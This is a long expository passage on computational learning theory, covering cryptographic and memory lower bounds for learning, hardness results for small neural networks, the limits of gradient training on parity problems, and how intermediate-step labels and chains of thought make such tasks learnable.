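If the box contains a function from the family, the predictor agrees at least 98 percent of the time. If the box contains a truly random function, earlier answers carry no information about the next one, so the predictor agrees half the time, however good the learner is. (The new input could repeat an old one, but the chance is below one in 10³⁴.) This gap of at least 48 percentage points contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, which requires that no efficient test can find a noticeable difference between the two cases. Even a learner that was right only 51 percent of the time would contradict it.

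The argument also covers learners that choose their own inputs and predictors of any form. Some other hardness results apply only when the rule must be written in a particular way. Suppose a bank approves an applicant who meets all the conditions in at least one of three groups. Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. But the same policy can be written as a list of requirements. Each requirement names three conditions, one from each group, and the applicant must meet at least one of them. A learner can find such a list quickly by starting with every possible requirement and deleting any that an approved applicant failed to meet.

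### Kearns and Valiant

Kearns and Valiant (1989) showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that even some classes of rules much simpler than ciphers cannot be learned efficiently if certain public-key systems are secure.

Suppose each example is a message encrypted with somebody's public RSA key, and its label is the last bit of the original message. A code breaker could make as many of these examples as they liked by choosing messages and encrypting them with the public key. So if a learner could use them to predict the labels of new encrypted messages, the code breaker could attack RSA with only the public key. Cryptographers have proved that guessing the last bit slightly better than chance is enough to recover the whole message, so even a very inaccurate learner would break RSA.

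A simple rule can do the decrypting. RSA decryption raises the encrypted number to a secret exponent, modulo the public number. Kearns and Valiant included in each example the encrypted number's square, the square of that, and so on, which anyone can calculate. Decryption then only requires multiplying the values that the secret exponent selects, and a polynomial-size Boolean formula (an expression built from "and", "or" and "not") can do this.

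"Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata" proves that if any one of three problems is hard, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than chance on several simple classes of functions. The classes are polynomial-size Boolean formulas; finite automata, which read input one symbol at a time and have a fixed number of internal states; and threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble simple neural networks. The three problems are inverting RSA, recognizing squares modulo a composite number whose factors are unknown, and factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

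For automata, the result depends on how the learner gets its data. Dana Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner can efficiently identify an automaton if it sees random labeled inputs and can also request labels for inputs it chooses. Her algorithm doesn't break RSA because it may request labels for strings that aren't encrypted messages, which someone who only intercepts messages can't do. Angluin and Kharitonov later proved, under similar cryptographic assumptions, that such requests don't help with learning Boolean formulas.

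### Parity with noise

For a parity rule, let a label of 1 mean "odd", and write sᵢ = 1 if bit i is one of the secretly chosen bits. Every example is then an equation modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the input 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1 and 111 has label 0:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the label depends on the first and last bits. This is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations. For n bits, n + 10 random examples determine the answer with probability above 99.9 percent, and elimination finds it in about n³ steps.

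Now suppose someone flips each label with probability 10 percent. Elimination adds equations together, which also combines their errors. The sum of 20 equations has the wrong label 49.4 percent of the time, so it gives almost no information about the secret. With 500 bits, elimination typically adds far more than 20 equations together.

The noisy data still determine the rule. A label with 10 percent noise carries up to 0.53 bits of information, so determining 500 secret bits takes at least about 940 examples, and slightly more than that is enough. With 2,000 examples, the correct rule disagrees with about 200 of the labels, while every one of the other 2⁵⁰⁰ − 1 rules almost certainly disagrees with more than 400. Checking every rule would therefore identify the correct one.

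*Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) gives the best general algorithm known. The algorithm tries to cancel bits while adding together as few equations as possible. It divides the n positions into blocks and sorts a huge number of examples by their contents in the first block. Adding two examples with the same contents turns that block into zeros. The algorithm repeats this for each following block until only the last one remains, then looks for sums with a single 1 left. The label of such a sum is a noisy estimate of one secret bit, and the majority of many such labels determines that bit.

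Each round doubles the number of original examples in a sum. If 500 bits are split into four blocks, each final sum combines eight examples and its label is right 58 percent of the time. But each block has 125 bits, so finding enough matches takes around 2¹²⁵ examples. Six blocks need only about 2⁸⁴, but each final sum then combines 32 examples and its label is right 50.04 percent of the time. The best compromise takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps and about as many examples, which is only slightly less than exponential.

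Later work has mostly reduced the number of examples. Vadim Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that n^(1+ε) examples, for any fixed ε above zero, are enough if the algorithm may run for 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps. The algorithm makes extra examples by adding together small random groups of the ones it has, which increases the noise. Cryptographers have found a similar result for learning with errors (LWE), a relative of the parity problem that replaces bits with whole numbers modulo q and flipped labels with small random errors. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only n + Θ(n/log log n) examples and 2^(Θ(n/log log n)) steps, for two ranges of modulus and error size.

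People have also trained neural networks to attack LWE. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks match or beat conventional ones at some parameter settings. But producing the training data takes a lot of computation, and success at particular settings doesn't show that the attacks are efficient for the whole problem.

### Buying time with data

Extra examples can sometimes replace computation, as with the bank's approval policy. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, Valiant's formula gives about 33,000 examples for a learner that looks for three groups of conditions, but that search is NP-hard. A learner that looks for a list of requirements instead only has to delete entries, though the formula then gives about 92 million examples because there are far more such lists. These numbers are upper limits on what each approach needs, so by themselves they don't prove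 that a fast learner must use more data.

The proof can use cryptography. Suppose a secret seed generates a table of n random-looking bits. Each example gives a position in the table and a scrambled copy of the seed, and its label is the bit at that position. The scrambling is a one-way function chosen so that the table still looks random to an efficient observer who has the scrambled seed. With unlimited time, a learner could recover the seed from a single example and generate the whole table. An efficient learner has to see the entries, which it can then easily look up. To be right 99 percent of the time, it needs to have seen 98 percent of the positions, which takes about 3.9n random examples.

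In *Computational Sample Complexity and Attribute-Efficient Learning*, Servedio (1999) proved that such a gap exists even for decision lists, chains of the form "if this, answer yes; otherwise, if that, answer no". For a particular class of these lists, a learner with unlimited computing time can succeed with a fixed number of examples, whatever the value of n, but under a standard cryptographic assumption every polynomial-time learner needs almost n. In *Using More Data to Speed-up Training Time*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Tromer (2012) constructed a problem in which a polynomial increase in data reduces running time exponentially, even when no rule in the class fits perfectly. They acknowledged that their problem was synthetic and asked whether natural problems behave the same way.

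*More Data Speeds Up Training Time in Learning Halfspaces over Sparse Vectors* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) gives a more natural example. Suppose there are n films, and each viewer has liked or disliked exactly three of them. The learner gives each film a weight, then predicts some fact about a viewer by adding the weights of the films they liked and subtracting the weights of those they disliked. It must do nearly as well as the best set of weights. About n examples contain enough information for this. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that uses about n² examples. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can succeed with order n examples if it is hard to prove that certain random logical formulas cannot be satisfied. Under a stronger version of this assumption, even n^1.499 examples are too few.

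In this case, more data of the same kind would let an efficient algorithm find the answer, but for the pseudorandom function no polynomial number of examples is enough.

### Memory

Gaussian elimination on noiseless parity is fast, but it must store about n equations of n bits each. Another method goes through all 2ⁿ candidate answers in turn, tests each on a few new examples, and then discards the examples. It needs only a little more memory than it takes to store one candidate. Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

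Unlike the cryptographic results, this theorem needs no unproven assumption. It holds even if P = NP, because it allows the learner unlimited computation between examples and restricts only its memory. For 1,000 bits, the threshold is 40,000 bits of memory, or 5 kilobytes, so the limit rarely matters for an ordinary computer. But the theorem shows that seeing each example once and keeping only a short summary can leave a learner with little chance of finding a rule, even when the data are free of noise and the rule is easy to compute.

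Raz and colleagues soon extended the method to small decision trees and other classes. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, also includes limits of this type for noiseless Gaussian regression, where the data are real numbers instead of bits.

### A task for quantum learners

Whether an answer is hidden can also depend on the kind of computer. Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2021), in *A Rigorous and Robust Quantum Speed-up in Supervised Machine Learning*, built a classification task from the discrete logarithm. The powers of 2 modulo 11, starting with 2⁰, are 1, 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, and then they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent that produces it, so the logarithm of 5 is 4. Nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to find discrete logarithms modulo a large prime, but a quantum computer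 could do it efficiently with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm.

In the task, a secret starting point marks off half of this circle of powers. Numbers in that half are labelled +1 and the others −1. If the half contains logarithms 2 to 6, the numbers labelled +1 are 4, 5, 8, 9 and 10. The labels have no obvious pattern when the numbers are listed by size, but the +1 labels form one unbroken run when the numbers are listed by logarithm.

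The quantum learner turns each number into a quantum state that overlaps with the states of numbers whose logarithms are close. It passes the measured overlaps to a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a boundary between two groups. Liu and colleagues proved that this works even with the statistical error that comes from measuring the overlaps a limited number of times. They also proved that, if discrete logarithms are hard to compute classically, no efficient classical learner can do noticeably better than guessing. As with RSA, anyone can make the examples, here by choosing a logarithm and computing the number from it.

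The quantum learner's only advantage is faster computation. Arunachalam and Ronald de Wolf proved in 2017 that, in Valiant's model, even giving a learner examples in quantum form reduces the number it needs by at most a constant factor. The task also requires a large, reliable quantum computer. Liu and colleagues designed it around Shor's algorithm, so it is weak evidence that quantum learners would do better on ordinary data.

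### Small neural networks

Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, very small networks can also compute rules that no efficient algorithm can learn. A halfspace is a rule that checks whether a weighted sum of inputs exceeds a threshold. An intersection of halfspaces answers yes only if every halfspace does, so it is a network with one hidden layer. The theorem covers intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any fixed ε above zero.

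The proof follows the same plan as Kearns and Valiant's but uses lattice-based encryption systems by Oded Regev. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Decrypting in these systems takes little more than a weighted sum and a check of where the result falls, so a small network can do it. A successful learner could therefore break the encryption, and this would give a way to find unusually short vectors in lattices, a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades. The method would work for the hardest lattices of a given dimension as well as for typical ones, so the theorem only needs to assume that the problem is hard for some lattices.

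The main reason to doubt that such theorems matter in practice is that real networks learn to recognize faces and translate languages. The hard examples contain encrypted messages, and the hard networks have weights that encode a secret key. There is no obvious reason for natural data to be encrypted. The theorems also allow any distribution of inputs, including one designed to defeat the learner. Efficient algorithms exist under more favorable assumptions. *Learning and Smoothed Analysis* (Kalai, Samorodnitsky and Teng, 2009) shows that they can learn decision trees and some logical formulas if the input bits are independent and each bit's probability of being 1 is slightly randomized. They can also learn a network with one hidden layer if its inputs follow a normal distribution and its weights satisfy a condition that rules out degenerate cases.

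*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020), by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, studies networks with one hidden layer whose weights are drawn at random, for example from a normal distribution. It proves that no efficient algorithm can learn most such networks on every distribution of inputs, assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute. So random weights alone don't make learning easy, though the result allows the input distribution to be chosen to make learning hard.

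Their next paper, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021), made the inputs normal instead. A local pseudorandom generator computes each output bit from a small, fixed number of seed bits. A well-known candidate uses five, with the formula

s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ ⊕ (s₄ ∧ s₅),

where ⊕ adds modulo 2 and ∧ means "and". The generator applies the formula to many publicly known lists of five positions in the seed. To turn this into a learning problem, let the input be a list of positions and the label be the output bit. If the output looks random, nobody can efficiently predict new labels from old ones. There are only about n⁵ possible lists, so with enough data a learner could simply record every answer. Daniely and Vardi therefore assumed that for any power of n, some fixed number of positions gives a generator with that many random-looking bits. They showed that a network with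 two hidden layers can extract the positions from normally distributed numbers and compute the label.

Those networks still have specially chosen weights, and changing the weights slightly might make the networks easy to learn. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, tested this possibility with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary picks a problem and random noise then changes it slightly. They proved that networks with two hidden layers and normally distributed inputs remain hard to learn after noise alters their weights. Networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn when noise alters both the weights and the distribution of inputs. Both results assume that local pseudorandom generators exist.

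Adding random noise to the network therefore does not remove the hard cases, but the noise is small and an adversary still chooses the network. These theorems do not show that the rules behind photographs or medical records resemble the hard ones, and the success of neural networks suggests that many do not. That evidence is biased, though, because people mostly hear about the tasks at which training succeeded. Some real data do contain ciphers, such as leaked lists that pair passwords with the outputs of one-way functions.

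### How firm the assumptions are

A proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish most of these results. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, but P ≠ NP would imply only that some cases are hard. *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Xiao, 2008) gives evidence that the usual proof techniques cannot derive hardness in typical cases from P ≠ NP. Each hardness result therefore depends on a more specific assumption.

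| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Pseudorandom functions are unlearnable | One-way functions exist |
| Formulas, automata and threshold circuits (Kearns and Valiant) | RSA, recognizing squares or factoring Blum integers is hard |
| Parity with noise | The problem is itself the assumption |
| Weights for sparse data (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz) | Random three-variable formulas are hard to refute |
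| Small networks (Klivans and Sherstov) | Problems on unstructured lattices are hard |
| Networks with random weights (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) | Certain random formulas are hard to refute |
| Networks with normal inputs or added noise (Daniely and Vardi, 2021; Daniely, Srebro and Vardi) | Local pseudorandom generators exist |
| The discrete-logarithm task (Liu and colleagues) | Discrete logarithms are hard for classical computers |
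| Parity with little memory (Raz) | Nothing |

Shor's algorithm also factors numbers, so Kearns and Valiant's theorem covers only classical learners. The quantum attack that Anthropic reported in November applies to certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularities that make encryption more efficient. The most practical attacks ignore these regularities, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, but Anthropic's AI-discovered quantum algorithm exploits them. For a lattice made of a fixed number of structured components of size n, it takes n^(O(log n)) steps. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

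Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured versions of LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson added that the computation the attack needs also grows exponentially with a power of the number of components. This growth matters because the current encryption standards, as CIRG points out, increase security by adding components while keeping n at 256. CIRG estimates that attacking the smallest standard versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

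Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, and some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen their theoretical foundation. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem uses unstructured lattices, so the new algorithm does not undermine it.

In October, OpenAI disproved another assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, and Anthropic followed with its own proof. The hypothesis said that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-variable clauses can be satisfied, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found a simpler proof. The new algorithm takes about 2^(O(n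 log log n/√log n)) steps for clauses of any fixed length, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

None of the results in the table assumes the exponential time hypothesis, but the algorithm does apply to some of their assumptions. Each output bit of a local pseudorandom generator restricts only a few seed bits, so a formula with short clauses can express the search for the seed, and the new algorithm can find the seed in slightly less than exponential time. The learning results assume only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and such an attack is still far out of reach. In practice the algorithm changes nothing yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

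The same algorithm has led to slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices, separate from Anthropic's quantum one. Smart (2026) worked out one version with ChatGPT in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* and found no realistic size at which it would beat conventional attacks.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that a British official whose agency received a briefing called the discovery new and valid. Nobody has publicly named the affected algorithms, so it is unknown whether the findings bear on the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant or of Liu and colleagues. A weakness at the key sizes people use also would not necessarily give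 a polynomial-time attack.

Attacks on practical ciphers are also improving. AES, the most common cipher, is a natural choice for the pseudorandom function in the opening example. In July, an Anthropic model found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones on a version of AES with only seven rounds of scrambling, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says*. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, which has at least ten rounds.

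Breaking a single cipher would do limited damage to the theory. The argument from pseudorandom functions requires only one secure one-way function of any kind. Even if someone found a fast classical algorithm for breaking RSA and factoring large numbers, the classes in Kearns and Valiant's theorem would remain hard to learn under Klivans and Sherstov's assumption. Klivans and Sherstov's small networks are threshold circuits, polynomial-size formulas can express them, and a standard reduction shows that automata are also hard to learn.

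## Patterns that gradient training misses, and how labels for intermediate steps help

Neural networks can also miss patterns that an efficient algorithm would find in the same data. Suppose each example has 100 random bits, and its label is the parity of ten of those bits, chosen secretly, with no errors. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to choose the ten bits. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices, so after 54 examples the expected number of wrong choices that still fit is about 0.001. A program that tested a billion choices per second would find the right one within five hours. Gaussian elimination is much faster, taking only about a million steps, but it needs slightly more than 100 examples because it doesn't use the fact that only ten bits matter.

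An ordinary neural network would probably do no better than chance in any practical amount of training time. Elimination combines individual examples exactly, whereas networks are usually trained using averages over many examples. For learners that use only averages, the computation required grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter.

### Learning from averages

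Michael Kearns gave the standard definition of learning from averages, the statistical query model. The learner submits a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the function's true average. For example, it could ask how often bit 7 of the input agrees with the label. It never sees individual examples. Most common learning methods can work this way, but Gaussian elimination can't.

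From here on, bits and labels are +1 or −1, so a parity is the product of the chosen bits. The correlation of two rules is the average of their product. The product of two different parities is itself a parity of at least one bit, which is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so their correlation is zero. A learner that has nine of the ten bits right and one wrong therefore agrees with the labels half the time, just like a learner that has none right.

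The statistical query dimension of a class measures how common this situation is. In one standard version, it is the largest number d such that the class contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d. Any two different parities of ten bits out of 100 have zero correlation, so the dimension is the size of the class, 1.73 × 10¹³.

A large dimension limits what the learner can find out from each query. The answer depends on the target h only through h's correlation with some fixed function g, whose values also lie between −1 and 1. The squares of these correlations, added over all candidates, total at most 1, for the same reason that the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. So at most 1/τ² candidates can correlate with g by more than the tolerance τ, and the learner may get the same answer for all the rest. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules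 out at most 10,000 candidates, and the learner needs about 1.7 billion queries.

A smaller tolerance doesn't avoid the problem. Halving it lets a query rule out four times as many candidates, but estimating an average twice as precisely takes four times as many examples. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, T queries with tolerance τ can identify the parity only if T/τ² is at least of order nᵏ.

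### Why the gradient reveals so little

Training usually works by gradient descent. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each network weight changes, and gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on which parity is the target. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the target, and ½(p(x) − h(x))² the loss. Let gⱼ(x) be the rate at which the output changes with weight j. Then the entry of the gradient for weight j is

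E[p(x)gⱼ(x)] − E[h(x)gⱼ(x)].

The first term is the same for every target. The second is a correlation between the target and a fixed function, so its squares again add up, over all candidates, to at most E[gⱼ(x)²]. Dividing by the number of candidates |H| gives the average for one candidate, and adding up over the weights gives

variance of the gradient across targets ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² is an upper limit on the average of the sum of all the gⱼ(x)².

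In the example, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically no larger than G divided by 4.2 million. The random error in an average of m examples shrinks as 1/√m, so this part would stand out from the error only in a batch of around 10¹³ examples. If any number of the 100 bits could matter, this part would be smaller than G divided by 10¹⁵. The bound applies to every architecture, including deeper or wider networks.

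Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to learn the parity of the relevant bits in its input, where each bit had an even chance of being relevant. The task became harder as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than chance within a reasonable time.

The argument assumes a target drawn at random from a large class. It doesn't explain why networks also struggle with one particular parity, such as that of all the bits, which a suitably designed network can learn. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that when a common type of network with one hidden layer is trained on any fixed parity above some minimum size, gradient descent with small random disturbances fails to produce anything meaningful.

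### Networks that carry out another algorithm

Gradient descent can still learn parities if someone designs the network for it. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD with one example per step can learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The network has polynomial size, and its starting weights don't depend on the rule to be learned. They are chosen so that training carries out that algorithm's steps. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns parities, even with moderate noise in the gradients.

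The result depends on seeing examples one at a time. Abbe and Sandon also proved a lower bound on the error of training with noisy gradients. For a random parity it is

error ≥ ½ − (J/σ)(1/m + 1/|H|)^¼,

where m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise, and J is the total length of the gradients that training would produce on random labels. When both the batch and the class are very large, the error stays close to one half. When m is 1, the bound rules out nothing.

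Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, found that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size relative to the precision of the gradients. In a batch of size b, one example can change the average gradient by about 1/b. If the computer rounds gradients to multiples of ρ and ρ is much smaller than 1/b, a specially designed network can still recover individual examples from the average. They proved that SGD can imitate any learner that uses examples if bρ is below 1/8. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical query learner. With a precision of about 0.001, the first result applies to batches of up to about 120 examples, while the second needs batches of many millions.

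Practical batch sizes often fall within the range of the positive result, so the statistical query bound can't be a general limit on SGD. But the positive result requires a designer to choose the learning algorithm and build it into the network's starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect an ordinary network with random starting weights to discover elimination. For ordinary networks, noiseless parity is a pattern that gradient training misses but another method would find. When the labels contain random errors, nobody knows an efficient algorithm to build into a network.

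### Progress during a plateau

Ordinary networks can learn parities when only a few bits matter. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network, from single artificial neurons to networks with 1,000 hidden units, on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, using new examples at every step. With a suitable learning rate, every kind of network reached 100 percent accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with larger batches.

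Accuracy usually stayed at chance for most of training and then rose suddenly. Several findings count against explaining this as a random search that eventually succeeds by luck. In a million runs, no network succeeded much earlier than usual, as some random searches would. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples were used in training. Very wide networks gained little speed from extra width, although a random search would be faster with more neurons searching at once.

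For example, suppose the label is the product of the first two of five bits, and a neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the loss is minus the product of label and output. The first change to weight i is then proportional to the average of label × bit i × majority vote of the five bits. For bit 1, the label times the bit is bit 2, whose correlation with the majority vote is 3/8. For bit 3, it is the product of the first three bits, whose correlation is −1/8. So the first step increases the weights of the two relevant bits and slightly decreases the others.

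For k relevant bits, with k even, the weights on relevant bits depend on products of k − 1 bits, and the weights on irrelevant bits depend on products of k + 1. Barak and colleagues use the fact that the majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter products. SGD gradually amplifies this difference, even while the network's predictions are no better than chance. With 101 bits, ten of them relevant, the two correlations are about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ in size, and measuring the difference between them would take around 10¹⁴ examples.

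Barak and colleagues measured the hidden progress by tracking the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. They also proved that a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums spends almost all of its training time with an error of at least 49 percent when k is at least 3 and the input is long. A researcher who stopped training during the plateau could wrongly conclude that the data contain nothing such a network can use.

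Some networks trained repeatedly on a limited set of examples first memorized them and only much later began to predict new ones correctly, a pattern called grokking. Reusing examples can therefore reduce the amount of data needed to far below nᵏ.

These experiments don't suggest that learning the ten-bit parity is feasible. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 bits out of 30, and about 630 million times as many ways to choose 10 out of 100. For larger inputs, training time also grew faster than the power law that fitted the small cases.

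### Rules with easier parts

Parity is unusually hard because partial knowledge of the rule doesn't improve the predictions at all. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure how far this is true of other rules. If bits are written as ±1, any function of them is a weighted sum of products of bits. When these products are listed in some order, each one contains a certain number of bits that haven't appeared in earlier products. The leap of the function is the largest of these numbers, in the order that makes the largest as small as possible.

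The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one new bit. The single product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has a leap of 4. Both functions depend on the same four bits and take about the same number of examples to determine. But SGD can learn the first function by finding z₁ and then using each known bit to detect the next more easily, while for the single product it has to find all four bits at once.

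The paper conjectures that ordinary networks learn almost all functions of a fixed number of relevant bits in about n^(L−1) steps of SGD, where L is the leap, or in about n steps if L is 1. For ten relevant bits out of 100, ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Function to learn | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all ten bits | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Product of all ten, plus product of the first five | 5 | 10⁸ |
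| Products of the first bit, the first two, and so on up to ten | 1 | 100 |

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, trained with a modified form of SGD on certain functions of normally distributed inputs. In a simulation with 100-bit inputs, they trained a network to compute a sum of four products. The products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, and each included all the bits from the previous one. The network learned the products in that order, with a plateau before each new group of bits.

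The extra terms in the table change the labels. A label that includes the product of the first five bits gives the learner information about a partial result, which reduces the predicted number of steps by a factor of ten billion.

### Labels for the running product

A teacher can go further and label each example with every partial product: the first relevant bit, then the product of the first two, and so on up to the tenth value, which is the original label. Each value is the previous one multiplied by one new bit, so multiplying two neighbouring values gives the new bit. The learner then only has to find which of the 100 input bits matches it. That bit has a correlation of 1 with the result and the others have a correlation of 0, so averages are enough to identify it. The learner makes ten searches among 100 candidates instead of one among 17 trillion.

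With these labels, 20 examples leave about 0.001 expected wrong candidates, a level that takes 54 examples with only a final label. But those 20 examples need 200 labels, ten for each. The additional labels reduce the computation needed, since the final labels alone already contained enough information.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a similar change on images. Each example was a group of small pictures of a line that sloped either up or down, and its label was the parity of the slopes. With only the group's label, a network learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When it also received a label for each picture, 2,500 steps were enough. Without the picture labels, the useful part of the gradient was so small for three or more pictures that rounding errors could hide it.

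In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that labels for intermediate steps can make an unlearnable task learnable. In their version of the parity problem, half the bits are relevant. The labels give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. With these labels, a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, learns the task in a polynomial number of training steps. Without them, gradient descent on the full average loss needs exponentially many steps.

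During training, the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. After training, it predicts each step from its own earlier predictions, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the individual steps' error rates. If each of ten steps fails once in a thousand cases, the final answer is wrong at most 1 percent of the time.

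They also trained a transformer the size of Google's BERT-base language model. It learned 32-bit parity easily with intermediate labels, but without them it learned nothing about the task in over 2 million steps. They cite a similar result from Maxwell Nye and colleagues, whose model added eight-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy when trained on written-out calculations, compared with about 35 percent when trained without them.

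The theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. A computer can calculate such a function with a polynomial number of simple logical operations, and the teacher labels the result of each operation. These functions include pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can predict from inputs and outputs alone. They become learnable with the labels because the intermediate values reveal what the key does at each step. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they recover a key from a chip's power consumption, which depends on the values the chip is processing.

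### Chains of thought

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that even a very simple model can learn to compute any efficiently computable function if it is trained on the right chains. The model scores each possible next token (a word or symbol) with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens, then outputs the highest-scoring one. It can't compute the parity of two bits in one step, but it can in several, because choosing the highest score at each step adds the nonlinearity that a weighted sum lacks.

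In a practical test, Malach trained a network to multiply four-digit numbers from written-out calculations. The network had 775 million parameters and none of the attention layers that transformers use. It performed about as well as a transformer with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained for arithmetic.

Malach proposed measuring the number of intermediate tokens, which he called length complexity, alongside the number of examples and computing time. A teacher can give fewer steps, but each is then harder to learn. In the ten-bit example, steps that add one bit each require a search among 100 candidates. If the teacher gives only the product of the first five bits and then the final answer, each step requires a search among 75 million candidates. For parities, Malach showed that the number of intermediate tokens can be as low as order log n, whereas Wies and colleagues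 used order n.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient step with teacher forcing, where training supplies the correct intermediate steps. When the transformer must instead build on its own earlier outputs, a logarithmic number of gradient steps is enough if additional data let it check whether the earlier intermediate steps are informative. Much of the speed comes from the network's design. A fixed part already computes the product of two bits, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each intermediate step.

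A long chain could still require more examples than a short one, because it has more places to make a mistake. Malach's general theorem assumes a separate rule for each of T steps and requires the error rate on each step to be T times lower than the rate allowed for the whole chain. But a language model applies the same network to every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* that when one fixed rule generates all the steps, the number of examples needed can be independent of the chain's length. They also constructed a simple class of rules that can express any computation and can be learned efficiently when the training data includes the chains.

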